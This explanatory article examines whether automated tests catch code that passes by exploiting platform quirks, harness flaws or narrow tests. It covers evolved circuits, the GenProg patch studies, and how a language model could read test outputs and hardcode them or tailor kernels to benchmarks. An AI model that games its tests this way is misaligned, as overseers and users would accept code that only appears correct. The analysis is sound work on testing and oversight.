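# Whether automated tests can catch AI-generated code that exploits behaviour outside its specification

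## What does it mean for code to exploit behaviour outside its specification?

Code exploits behaviour outside its specification when it passes its checks by relying on something the specification does not promise. It may produce the right answer but depend on whatever an earlier program left in memory, or on how one model of chip reacts to an undocumented instruction. It may also produce a wrong answer and pass because its tests have a gap. "Exploit" here does not imply an attack or a plan, and programmers have written such code by accident for as long as there have been computers. The question has become more pressing now that AI systems write code, since people and automatic pipelines often accept that code because it passes its tests.

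### Specifications and tests

A specification states what a program must do and what it may rely on. Part of it describes the task, such as returning the total of a list of numbers. The rest describes the platform, which consists of the programming language, the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) and the processor. The task part often exists only as an understanding among the people who wanted the program. Barr, Harman and colleagues note in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of research on how to judge a program's output, that testers of many systems have no formal specification and must check the behaviour by hand.

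A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the actual result with the expected result. ASTQB's *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3* defines a test as passing if the two match. A test suite is a collection of tests that run together, and many tools show a passing suite in green.

A test needs an oracle, which supplies the expected result or at least a rule for recognising a good one. William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. In a later passage, which the software-testing site DevelopSense quotes, he described the oracle as an "external mechanism" for checking output and gave tables, hand-calculated values and simulated results as examples. Another common oracle is a reference solution, which is an older, trusted implementation. Oracles can be wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes a miss, where a tester believes that a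 faulty program has passed, from a false alarm, where a tester believes that a sound program has failed.

The test harness runs the submitted code, feeds it inputs, passes its outputs to the oracle, and records the verdict and often the running time. Like other software, a harness has faults. It frequently shares a machine, and sometimes a region of memory, with the code under test, in which case Howden's word "external" is not quite accurate.

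### What the C standard leaves open

The C programming language has unusually explicit terms for what a platform does and does not guarantee. Its standard divides the behaviour it leaves open into classes. The definitions below come from ISO/IEC's *N1570 Committee Draft* (2011), a draft of the C11 edition, which the C23 edition has since replaced.

Behaviour is *implementation-defined* where the standard leaves a choice, such as the size of an integer, to the compiler's developers and requires them to document it. Vogelaar notes in *Defining the Undefined in C* that compilers for 16-bit processors typically gave an integer two bytes and those for 32-bit processors four. A two-byte integer can hold values only up to 32,767, so a program that counts to 40,000 in an integer variable would typically work on a 32-bit processor but fail on a 16-bit one.

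Behaviour is *unspecified* where ISO/IEC's text permits several outcomes and leaves open which of them occurs on a given occasion. The compiler's makers need not document the choice, and it need not come out the same way twice. The standard's own example is the order in which a program evaluates the arguments of a function. Suppose that a program contains the line

`subtract(read_next(), read_next())`

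and that the next two numbers in its input are 7 and 3. If the left-hand call runs first, the result is 4. If the right-hand call runs first, it is −4. Both outcomes comply with the standard.

An operation has *undefined* behaviour if the standard imposes no requirements on it. The function below should add up an array (a row of values in memory) of five numbers. C counts the elements from 0, so they are `a[0]` to `a[4]`, but the loop runs one step too far and reads `a[5]`.

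```c
int total(int a[5]) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i <= 5; i++)
        sum = sum + a[i];
    return sum;
}
```

If a program makes this read, the standard allows it to do anything, including return whatever lies next in memory or stop. According to Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft paper from a study group of the C standards committee, the main reason is that C's designers wanted a language that was fast and simple to implement. Defining the result would require every implementation to track the array's limits and check each access against them. The programmer is therefore responsible for keeping the index in range. Compilers assume that the programmer has done this when they optimise, and they sometimes delete code as a result.

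Much undefined behaviour looks dependable in practice. Svoboda lists the conventions that hold on most machines: a signed integer that grows too large wraps round to a negative number, and a read from memory that the program never filled returns whatever is there. Programmers who see this every day may never learn that the standard does not require it, or may mistake it for implementation-defined behaviour. The draft adds that, on the study group's reading, a program that *could* perform an undefined operation is still well defined until it does so. For example, a program that takes an index from the user and writes to that position in a five-element array breaks no rule while users type numbers from 0 to 4. If a test suite tries only those numbers, the program stays within the standard on every test run.

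The line between defined and undefined behaviour is sometimes unclear. The 1999 C standard's description of the remainder operator did not cover the most negative integer divided by −1. The remainder is mathematically 0, but the quotient is too large for the type. Readers inferred that the case was undefined, and the 2011 edition made this explicit. Under the ISO/IEC standard, behaviour that the text fails to define is undefined, just as if the text had expressly labelled it so.

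### The same gap in hardware

A processor's manual is also a specification, and the chip does more than the manual describes. Several processors of the 1970s, including the MOS 6502 and the Zilog Z80, executed instruction codes that their official documents didn't list. Transistors were scarce, so designers often left out the circuitry for detecting invalid codes, and an invalid code did whatever the wiring happened to produce. Some of these instructions were useful, but two on the Motorola 6800 made the processor count endlessly through memory until someone reset it. A manufacturer can change or remove an undocumented instruction in the next version of the chip without notice, because it never promised to support it.

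Timing is a more ordinary case. ISO/IEC's draft C standard defines a program's observable behaviour by what it writes to files, how it deals with interactive devices, and its accesses to variables the programmer has marked "volatile". The definition does not include how long any of this takes. Programmers still write code that depends on timing, for instance by inserting instructions that only use up a known number of clock ticks. On a faster chip the pause is shorter, so a program that needed it may fail even though every instruction still does what the manual describes.

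A chip's digital description represents each signal as 0 or 1, but the physical voltage varies continuously and depends on temperature, neighbouring wires and small differences between chips. Engineers design circuits so that these effects do not change the result. A circuit that relies on them can work on one chip and fail on another of the same model, as happened with some circuits that researchers evolved by automated search.

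### Three ways to pass without being correct

Barr and colleagues define a *stimulus* as anything that can change a program's observable behaviour, which includes platform settings, the contents of a database and the state of a device as well as the inputs the tester supplies. Let f(i, e) be the program's output on input i in environment e, where e covers all the other stimuli, such as the compiler and its settings, the chip and the contents of memory. The specification allows a set I of inputs and a set E of environments, and the program is correct if f(i, e) is an acceptable answer for every i in I and every e in E. A typical test suite examines only f(i₁, e₀), …, f(iₙ, e₀), a limited number of inputs in the single environment of the test machine.

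A **platform exploit** gives right answers on the test machine by relying on behaviour that the platform does not guarantee. In symbols, f(i, e₀) is right for every i, but f(i, e) is wrong for some other permitted e. The faulty `total` function is a platform exploit if the memory just past the array always holds zero on the test machine. The extra read then adds nothing, so the total is correct for any five numbers. Testing more inputs will not expose the fault, but changing a compiler setting might.

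A **harness exploit** gives wrong answers, or none, and passes because of a weakness in the harness. Suppose the harness runs `total` inside its own process and treats a process that ends normally as a success. A version of `total` that immediately ends the process and reports normal completion passes every test without adding anything up. Barr and colleagues call an oracle *sound* if it accepts only what a hypothetical "ground truth" oracle, which is always right, would accept. A harness exploit breaches soundness, either in the oracle or in the machinery that reports to it. In a platform exploit, by contrast, each verdict may be true, but people draw the wrong conclusion from it.

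**Overfitted code** gives correct results f(i₁, e₀) to f(iₙ, e₀) on the tested inputs but fails on other inputs in I, even on the same machine and with a harness that reports results accurately. A crude version of `total` stores the test lists with their sums and returns 0 for any other list. Another version, more likely to be accidental, skips negative numbers, which the tests don't include.

Harness exploits and platform exploits can be hard to tell apart. For example, a program might find the correct answer in memory because the harness had just run the reference solution and not cleared it. This looks like a platform exploit, since the program gives correct answers during the test by relying on leftover memory, which no platform promises. It is still best classed as a harness exploit, because it stops working without the harness, even on the same machine, where a platform exploit would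 still work.

All three pass because the tests compare the actual result with the expected one and don't check how the program produced it. The version that overruns the array and the table both return the same number as the correct `total`. The version that ends the process early never reaches the comparison, but the harness still records a pass.

None of them requires intent either. The overrun comes from typing `<=` instead of `<`, one of the most common mistakes in programming. A line that ends the process could be left over from debugging. Someone could also have written each of these on purpose, and the test result would be the same. Whether code is an exploit depends on how it relates to its specification, so we can judge it without knowing what the author, human or machine, intended.

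### When reliance on unpromised behaviour is legitimate

This kind of dependence is so common that software engineers have a law about it, called Hyrum's law. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, noticed while updating the company's shared code that even the simplest change to a library caused failures in some distant system. Google's book on software engineering states that once an API (the interface through which one program uses another) has enough users, its written contract no longer matters, and "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody".

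The book's example is a hash-based set, a data structure that stores items in whatever order makes them quick to find. If five words are inserted, they come out in some other order. Most programmers know not to rely on this order, but programs come to rely on it anyway. Some languages now deliberately shuffle the order to prevent this, and some code uses the shuffling as a source of random numbers. Similarly, so many C programs assumed that signed integers wrap round when they grow too large that GCC, a widely used compiler, added a setting in version 4.2 to turn off the optimisations that broke those programs. Svoboda describes the result as a grey area, in which unsound code gets behaviour that is fairly reliable but undocumented.

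Such dependence is not always a defect, and the C standard allows for it. A *strictly conforming* program must not produce output that depends on any implementation-defined, unspecified or undefined behaviour. A merely *conforming* program is one that some conforming compiler accepts, and it may depend on that compiler's nonportable features. An engineer who writes control software for one microcontroller, with one compiler, can legitimately rely on the size of an integer there. Compiler makers publish documents for this purpose, such as IAR's *Implementation-defined behavior for Standard C*. Some implementations even define operations that the standard leaves undefined, such as writing outside an array or following a null pointer (an address that refers to nothing), and on those implementations the behaviour is part of the specification.

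Documentation makes the reliance legitimate, but it is sometimes missing. Vogelaar found that Clang, another major C compiler, had no such account of its choices beyond what its manual might contain. The study group behind Svoboda's draft holds that programmers should trust only explicit documentation, and that testing a construct on one's own platform is not enough to assume it will always behave the same way. A passing test suite is the same kind of evidence, so it is also insufficient.

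Google's book takes a more lenient view, based mainly on how long the code will be used. Assuming a particular hash order is fine if the code will be short-lived and the hardware, language runtime and data structure won't change. The assumption is incorrect if nobody knows how long the code will live. It can also spread unnoticed, as when a library sends values to another program in hash order and that program comes to depend on the order.

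The two positions can be reconciled. A hash order is always some order of the same items, so a wrong guess about it does limited damage, and relying on it may be reasonable in a script that runs once. Undefined behaviour has no such limits, and its outcome can change within the hour if someone recompiles the same source with a different setting. Relying on integer size is safe while the documented platform stays fixed. It becomes a fault if someone moves the code to a machine with smaller integers, and it is a fault from the start if the task required portability. The overrun in `total` is a fault from the start on any platform whose documentation does not define the read, no matter how often the answer has been right.

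## Why does automated search find such solutions?

An automated search generates candidate designs, measures how each one behaves, and builds new candidates from those that scored best. It selects designs only by these measurements, so it keeps one that depends on a peculiarity of the machine as readily as one that doesn't. The best-known demonstration is an electronics experiment that Adrian Thompson ran at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s and described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996).

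### Thompson's tone discriminator

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit changes when a computer writes new settings into its memory. His model, the Xilinx XC6216, had 64 × 64 cells. Each cell could compute a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbours and pass signals on to them. The experiment used only a 10 × 10 corner. A string of 1,800 bits set what each of the 100 cells computed and where its signals went, so there were about 10⁵⁴² possible configurations.

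The circuit had to distinguish two square waves (signals that switch abruptly between two voltages), one at 1 kHz and one at 10 kHz. Ideally, it would output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy for a circuit with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the input, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell passed on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while the waves took roughly 100,000 times as long to repeat. Many people thought the task was impossible.

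The search was a genetic algorithm, a procedure loosely modelled on natural selection. It began with 50 random bit strings and tested each on the real chip. It then copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, so that the best string averaged twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. Each new string had a 0.7 probability of combining the beginning of one parent with the end of another. Mutation then flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

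To score a candidate, the equipment played it ten half-second bursts of tone, five at each frequency, in random order. An analogue integrator, an instrument that adds up a voltage over time, gave a reading iₜ for each burst t. Thompson defined fitness as

fitness = (1/10) · | k₁ · Σ iₜ (over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ · Σ iₜ (over the 10 kHz bursts) |

where k₁ and k₂ are nearly equal constants. A circuit therefore scored well if its average output voltage differed greatly between the two tones. Because of the absolute value, it did not matter which tone produced the high voltage.

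Thompson needed the two constants because of a flaw in the measurement. The integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so when he set both constants to 1, a circuit that merely copied its input to its output earned a small score. The search got stuck on these useless circuits, which were harness exploits in the previous section's terms, until he adjusted the constants so that copying scored zero.

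The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts, and after 220 generations the best one was essentially copying its input. By generation 1,100 the output was almost perfectly steady for the 1 kHz tone. Later generations lost this steadiness and produced waveforms that, in Thompson's words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The output looked perfect by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson continued the run to generation 5,000 and saw no further change. At five seconds per trial, the roughly 250,000 trials took two to three weeks.

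The strange waveforms arose because Thompson did not hold the candidate circuits to the usual rules of digital design. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output normally sits at one of two extremes, which engineers treat as 0 and 1. Designers follow rules to keep this description accurate. They use a clock, for example, to give voltages time to settle before other parts of the circuit act on them. Thompson's score also did not penalise in-between voltages inside the circuit, so the search produced an analogue circuit built from digital parts.

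### The cells without a connection

The finished circuit was full of feedback loops, and Thompson wanted to know which cells it needed. He first discarded every cell that had no chain of wires leading to the output, leaving about half. He then looked for the largest set he could *clamp*, or fix at a constant 0 or 1, without harming performance. A program clamped a random cell, measured the circuit for longer than the original trials had, and released the cell if the score fell. Some cells in one corner had effects too small for the program to detect individually, although clamping all of them noticeably harmed performance. Thompson checked these by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes after each change. He concluded that the circuit needed only 32 cells.

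A few cells mattered even though no chain of wires connected them to the output. Clamping one of these cells in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a slight delay, but clamping another at the bottom right badly degraded the circuit, even though no neighbour used the result it computed. Thompson suggested that the cells might interact through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring components, but did not claim to have established either mechanism.

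Popular retellings are often less careful. One, quoted in the online discussion *genetic fpga*, gives the number of working gates as 37. Others present the electromagnetic explanation as a finding, or report that disabling an unconnected cell stops the whole circuit.

Further study also explained part of the circuit's behaviour. Gordon and Bentley's review of the field, *On Evolvable Hardware*, reports that Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell spent months analysing the circuit and called its workings "bizarre". They found that it went completely quiet while the input voltage was high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the voltage falling, the output correctly reflected how long the high period had lasted. The unconnected cells lay on or beside the paths of signals whose timing was critical, and changing the delays of those signals in a simulation had a similar effect to disturbing the cells.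 The source of the timing remained uncertain. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* names parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of charge in a circuit's parts, as a possible source.

### Where the circuit stopped working

During the run, the chip's temperature stayed within 5°C of about 31°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that 10-degree range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. He also cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, and the output for the 1 kHz tone showed brief pulses up to 5 volts. The circuit's only time reference was the natural speed of its components, which changes with temperature.

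Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, compared this ±5°C range with the range of about ±60°C over which most commercial integrated circuits function. The chip had a normal commercial rating, so the evolved circuit was a platform exploit. It gave the right answers in the laboratory but failed at temperatures that the manufacturer permitted.

To investigate whether the circuit would work on another chip of the same model, Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the original chip. The circuit that was best in the old position lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

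This result is milder than the common story that the circuit failed everywhere except where it evolved. People close to the work exaggerated the failure early on. In 1998 Layzell wrote that the circuit "failed to work" on another chip or another area of the same chip. Gordon and Bentley also describe the design as not portable in either case. Its performance did get worse on a second chip, but the 1996 paper covers only the move within one chip, where the loss was modest and easy to repair.

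### Evolving for more than one environment

As a remedy, Thompson proposed in the same paper to test every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit could then score well only if it worked under all of these conditions. He warned that this might not succeed, because no set of trials could include every combination.

According to Gordon and Bentley, Thompson then continued evolving the final population of the first experiment on five chips, which he kept at the limits of the conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate, including temperature, power supply, electrical load on the output and position on the chip. Some robustness evolved in four of the five cases. In a later run, Thompson and Layzell again tested under varied conditions and also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal, which the circuits could use or ignore. The winning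 circuit used it. A purely digital simulation reproduced the circuit's behaviour exactly, so it no longer depended on analogue effects, even though nobody had required it to be digital.

More varied testing does not always help. Varying the trials made Thompson's circuits less dependent on their platform. Gordon and Bentley contrast this result with an attempt by Julian Miller and Peter Thomson to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers. There are only 64 possible pairs of inputs, but when Miller and Thomson scored candidates on a fixed selection of them, they did not obtain a circuit that worked for all 64. Drawing a new random selection in each generation did not solve the problem either, and the circuits remained overfitted to the inputs.

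Xilinx later discontinued the XC6200 series, and other manufacturers kept the format of their chips' settings secret, which largely ended this kind of experiment for two decades. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter revived it in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), using the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern chip whose format other engineers had worked out. They reproduced one of Thompson's earlier tasks, evolving a circuit that emits pulses at a chosen low frequency without a clock, but were still trying to reproduce the tone discriminator at the time.

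Whitley and colleagues' circuit depended on its surroundings more than the tone discriminator had. They loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third pulsed at a very different frequency, around 30 kHz. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to 0 volts. When they refrigerated it to 7°C, the circuit produced its normal output only after warming up for several minutes. They had scored circuits by counting pulses over one second, and the best circuit reached the right count with irregularly spaced pulses, so later measurements strayed from the target by as much as 100 Hz.

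### The evolved radio

Some evolved circuits depended on objects outside the chip. Layzell built a board on which a computer could connect transistors in almost any arrangement, and used it to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a repeating signal on their own. The target was a 25 kHz oscillator with ten transistors and no capacitors. In preliminary trials he had rewarded only proper oscillation, but random networks of transistors almost never oscillated. To give the search a starting point, he also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was just noise.

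Ten of 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Bird and Layzell recount that some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The waves happened to be stable enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open electronic switch provided the very high input resistance that a receiver needs. Holding a hand near one of these circuits raised its output voltage.

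Some of Layzell's other circuits used the oscilloscope he had attached to observe them as part of the circuit, and stopped working when he unplugged it. Another oscillated until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. It worked again when he reloaded it, whether or not the iron was on, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. It apparently needed an electrical charge that only this order left behind, much as a faulty program may need whatever an earlier program left in memory.

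The radio resembles both a platform exploit and a harness exploit. It relied on an environment that nobody had guaranteed, but it was also never a working oscillator, and a longer measurement would have shown this. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports a clearer harness exploit. Its evolved circuits ran at a multiple of the target frequency, which the measurement could not distinguish from the target. Layzell had included a frequency converter to exclude this error, but his search still found circuits that exploited the brief measurement and the credit for noise.

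### The same pattern in software

Automated search can also exploit the limits of a simulator. According to Gordon and Bentley, John Koza and colleagues used a standard circuit simulator to evolve many analogue circuits that they could not build in reality, because the designs relied on such things as extremely high currents, which the simulator allowed.

Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and colleagues collected dozens of similar stories from researchers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which first circulated in 2018. In one, Robert Feldt was evolving programs to control a cable that brakes landing aircraft, and scored them partly on how little force they put on the aircraft. Some programs quickly earned perfect scores by applying a force that would have broken a real aircraft apart. The number was too large for the memory reserved for it, so the simulator recorded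 it as zero. The specification concerned the force in newtons, but the score used the stored number, which matched that force only within the expected range.

Another story comes from a university course in which students' programs played a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved player made moves on extremely distant squares. Opposing programs tried to enlarge their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a win for the evolved player. The rules did not forbid the move, and the weakness was in the other programs, which had never received such an input.

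In Charles Ofria's study, populations of small self-copying programs evolved to evade a test. He wanted to block every mutation that made a program copy itself faster, so his system ran each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds in the main population rose anyway. The test environment supplied recognisable inputs, and the surviving mutants copied slowly when they received those inputs and quickly otherwise. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Programs evolved that sped up only some of the time, at random, so some of them still passed. Neither strategy required any understanding of the test, because the system deleted the mutants that failed and those that passed left descendants.

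### How selection produces exploits

Harding, Miller and Rietman, in *Evolution in Materio*, describe evolution in such experiments as "blindly optimizing a fitness function given the physical medium". In the notation of the previous section, with fₓ for the output of candidate x, the search computes a score

s(x) = S( fₓ(i₁, e₀), …, fₓ(iₙ, e₀) )

from the outputs on n inputs in the test environment e₀, and decides from s(x) alone whether to keep x. Two candidates with the same outputs therefore have the same chance of survival, even if one follows every rule in the chip's manual and the other needs a soldering iron on the next bench. If the score also covers running time or size, the cheaper candidate wins.

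The scoring formula does not include the designer's abstractions, such as "gate", "clock" or "array of five elements". Engineers need these abstractions because nobody can calculate the behaviour of every piece of metal and silicon at once. Thompson describes the usual strategy as breaking a system into parts, restricting how the parts interact, and repeating this at higher levels. A search that measures the finished object does not calculate its behaviour, so it doesn't need these restrictions. Whenever an accidental interaction raises the score, selection keeps it, and later changes build on it.

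A search can find a correct solution even when an exploit would also earn full marks. Which one it finds depends on how common each kind is among the candidates and how easily small, rewarded steps lead to it. Half of Layzell's runs produced real oscillators. Thompson's later experiment shows that changing the trials and the available components can change which kind the search finds. But when the tests are narrow, there can be many more ways to pass them than to do the task.

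### Efficient or merely fragile?

Thompson regarded the circuit's use of its physical medium as an achievement. He thought conventional design wastes most of what transistors can do because it forces them to behave as ideal switches. He considered it reasonable to claim that his circuit used significantly less silicon than a human designer would need, though he conceded that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) hypothesised more generally that conventional methods never consider most possible circuits, and that evolution might find better ones among those.

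Engineers object that restrictions make designs more reliable. Layzell illustrates this with a common transistor, the BC109, whose amplification is typically 350 but ranges from 200 to 800 between individual transistors. An engineer who knows the exact value can build an amplifier with only two additional resistors, but it fails if the transistor is replaced with another BC109. The standard design needs about four times as many additional components but works with any BC109 whose amplification is above a minimum. Layzell also lists difficulty of analysis as a drawback, because engineers cannot easily predict when a circuit will fail if they do not know how it works.

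The BC109 example weakens Thompson's claim about efficiency. A circuit that works over a 10-degree range and one that works over a 100-degree range meet different specifications, and some of the components that evolution saved may be needed for the wider range. His comparison would be fair only against a human design with equally modest requirements. His broader point still holds, because a circuit tuned to one chip may be useful to someone who owns that chip and keeps it at a constant temperature. But the engineer is right about products that must work in every customer's home. Layzell considered testing on several devices the only practical way to get reproducible circuits, but worried that it would hide useful physical effects that nobody had yet discovered.

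### Language models and blind mutation

Thompson's algorithm configured chips by flipping bits, with no information about what each bit did. A language model, by contrast, has learned from large amounts of human-written code, most of which respects the rules of its language, and it usually receives a description of the task. It can often write a correct program at the first attempt. It is much less likely than random mutation to find a dependence as obscure as Layzell's soldering iron, because few of its proposals resemble random code.

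A language model's prior knowledge can make some exploits easier to reach. Thompson's early experiments failed because they measured only whether the output was above or below a threshold, while evolution needed a path of small improvements. A language model does not need such a path, because if it has access to the test program, it can read the expected outputs and write code that returns them. It may also have learned from published code that a particular compiler or chip usually behaves in a convenient way that its documentation does not guarantee.

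Automated search selects programs by their score, whichever method it uses. During reinforcement learning, a training method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely, developers may have a model write programs and reward it when the programs pass tests. After training, a pipeline may ask the model for many programs and keep the fastest one that passes, or repeatedly return the best program to the model for revision. Automatic program repair used a similar loop before language models were common. In each case, a GPU kernel (a small program for a graphics processor) tailored to the few input sizes in a benchmark can score at least as well as a general kernel.

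A simple calculation shows why this matters even if exploits are rare. Suppose that each proposed program is correct with probability p and is an exploit that passes the tests with probability q. All other proposals fail. The share of exploits among the programs that pass is then

q / (p + q)

Suppose q, the chance that an attempt produces an exploit that passes the tests, is one in a thousand (an illustrative figure). If the model writes a correct program once in a hundred attempts, about one passing program in eleven is an exploit. If it writes a correct program only once in ten thousand attempts, ten in eleven are exploits. The share is higher on the harder task because the model writes fewer correct programs while producing exploits at the same rate.

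## How much does a passing test suite prove?

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1972), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra himself noted an exception: if a function has a finite set of inputs, a tester can prove it correct by trying them all. Miller and Thomson's three-bit multiplier has only 64 pairs of inputs, so a complete test takes an instant. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ pairs, and at a billion tests per second a complete test would take about 585 years. For most programs, testers therefore have to rely on a sample of inputs.

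### What a sample can show

Let p be the fraction of permitted inputs on which a program gives a wrong answer. If a tester draws n inputs at random and independently, the program passes all n tests with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of passing 100 tests whose inputs are chosen independently at random. Its chance of passing 1,000 such tests is about 0.004%.

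The same formula gives an upper limit on p for a program that has passed. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a program passes all n tests, each drawn independently at random from the inputs it will face in use, the 95% upper bound on its probability of failure per input, p, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If p were larger than 3/n, the program would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. The bound is about 3% after 100 passes and about 0.3% after 1,000. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million passes.

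Human testers usually pick inputs where they expect trouble, such as an empty list or the largest possible integer, rather than drawing them at random. This often finds faults with far fewer tests, but the formula no longer applies.

### When a search has chosen the program

Suppose a search tries 1,000 programs, each wrong on 1% of inputs, and keeps those that pass 100 random tests. On average, it keeps about 366. With 1,000 tests, it keeps almost none (0.04 on average). But adding tests helps less when faults affect fewer inputs. If each program is wrong on only 0.01% of inputs, about 905 of the 1,000 programs pass all 1,000 tests.

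The rule of three also fails when a search selects a program by its test results, because the rule applies only to a program chosen before the tests are run. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs has a 0.6% chance of passing 100 tests, but if a search tries 1,000 such programs, about six will pass on average. Anyone who sees only one of those six and applies the rule will conclude that the program is probably wrong on fewer than 3% of inputs.

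The bound can be corrected for selection if the search generates all its programs without any information about the tests. For N candidates, the bound rises from about 3/n to about ln(N/0.05)/n. With 1,000 candidates and 100 tests, it is roughly 10% instead of 3%. The increase is moderate because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

No such correction works once the search can adapt its programs to the tests. A program that stores the expected outputs passes every test, however many there are, and can be wrong on every other input. Repeated revision can have a similar effect more gradually, since each failed test guides the next change. The tests are then no longer an independent sample of the program's behaviour. Held-out tests, which the search cannot access or use for selection, restore the original calculation until someone starts using them to select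 programs.

### When the fault never appears on the test machine

The fraction p also depends on where the tests run. In the first section's notation, p is the share of inputs i for which f(i, e₀) is wrong in the test environment e₀. For a platform exploit, such as the faulty `total` function on a machine where the extra read always adds zero, p = 0. The function then passes with probability 1ⁿ = 1 for any n.

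To find failures that occur only in some permitted environments, a tester has to sample environments as well. If a program fails in a fraction r of them, it passes in m randomly chosen environments with probability (1 − r)ᵐ. In practice m is usually small, which leaves a high upper bound on r. Thompson proposed testing each evolved circuit on about ten chips. If a circuit works on ten randomly chosen chips, the 95% upper bound on the share of chips on which it fails is still 26%, even before allowing for selection. With software, testers also cannot sample compilers that do not exist yet.

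### Patches that only had to pass

Researchers in automatic program repair encountered these problems before language models wrote much code. One of the best-known repair tools, GenProg, starts with a faulty C program and a test suite with at least one failing test. It looks for the fault among the statements that run during the failing tests. It then deletes statements or inserts code copied from elsewhere in the program, because programmers who get something wrong in one place have often written the same logic correctly in another. A genetic algorithm, similar to Thompson's, combines and mutates the patches that pass the most tests until one passes them all or time runs out.

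GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in widely used programs, including the PHP and Python interpreters. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the 414 patches behind this claim. It found that only 110 were *plausible*, meaning that they gave correct outputs on every test GenProg had used to accept them.

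The other 304 had passed because of faults in the harness or the test scripts. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program reported a normal exit, and did not check the image. GenProg had accepted 155 patches for libtiff, of which 137 gave wrong outputs. For PHP, the harness ran a test script written in PHP on the newly patched interpreter, so a patch could change the behaviour of the script used to test it. The harness also read only part of the exit status, so it recorded some crashes as passes. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches were plausible.

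Qi and colleagues found that only 5 of the 110 plausible patches were correct, and these repaired 2 of the 105 defects. They wrote a new test to expose the error in each plausible but incorrect patch, so readers need not rely on their judgement alone. They also found that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes in what a program did rather than bugs.

Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to deleting part of the program or making it return early. Typically, one test exercised a faulty feature that no other test needed, so removing the feature made the failure disappear. One libtiff defect was an incorrect check against integer overflow. GenProg's patches removed the check, reopening a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code. Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary work, such as decompressing non-empty files.

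Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali that could only remove functionality, to see how much GenProg's more elaborate search contributed. Kali could delete a statement or block, make a condition always true or always false, or insert an early return. They compared Kali with GenProg and two related tools: RSRepair, which replaces the genetic algorithm with random search, and AE, which searches deterministically.

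| Tool | Defects attempted | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as every other tool on both measures. The other tools' developers had reported 55, 24 and 54 repaired defects.

Some of the accepted patches were platform exploits. They removed code that initialized a variable, so the program read whatever was already in memory. That value happened to work on the test machine, but Qi and colleagues warned that the patch could fail in another environment where the value was different.

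Better tests did not make GenProg produce correct patches. Qi and colleagues fixed the harness, added the tests that exposed the bad patches, and repeated the runs that had produced them. GenProg found 13 new patches for two defects, all plausible but wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, it found none. They thought GenProg could express few correct patches. Another repair system, SPR, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could express only 3 of those. GenProg's search also got little guidance from test scores, because most of the programs had only one failing test, which left no partial success to build on. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports a similar result for 224 bugs in Java programs. Automatically generated tests often changed which patch a tool produced, but were not effective at turning incorrect patches into correct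 ones.

### Measuring overfitting with a second test suite

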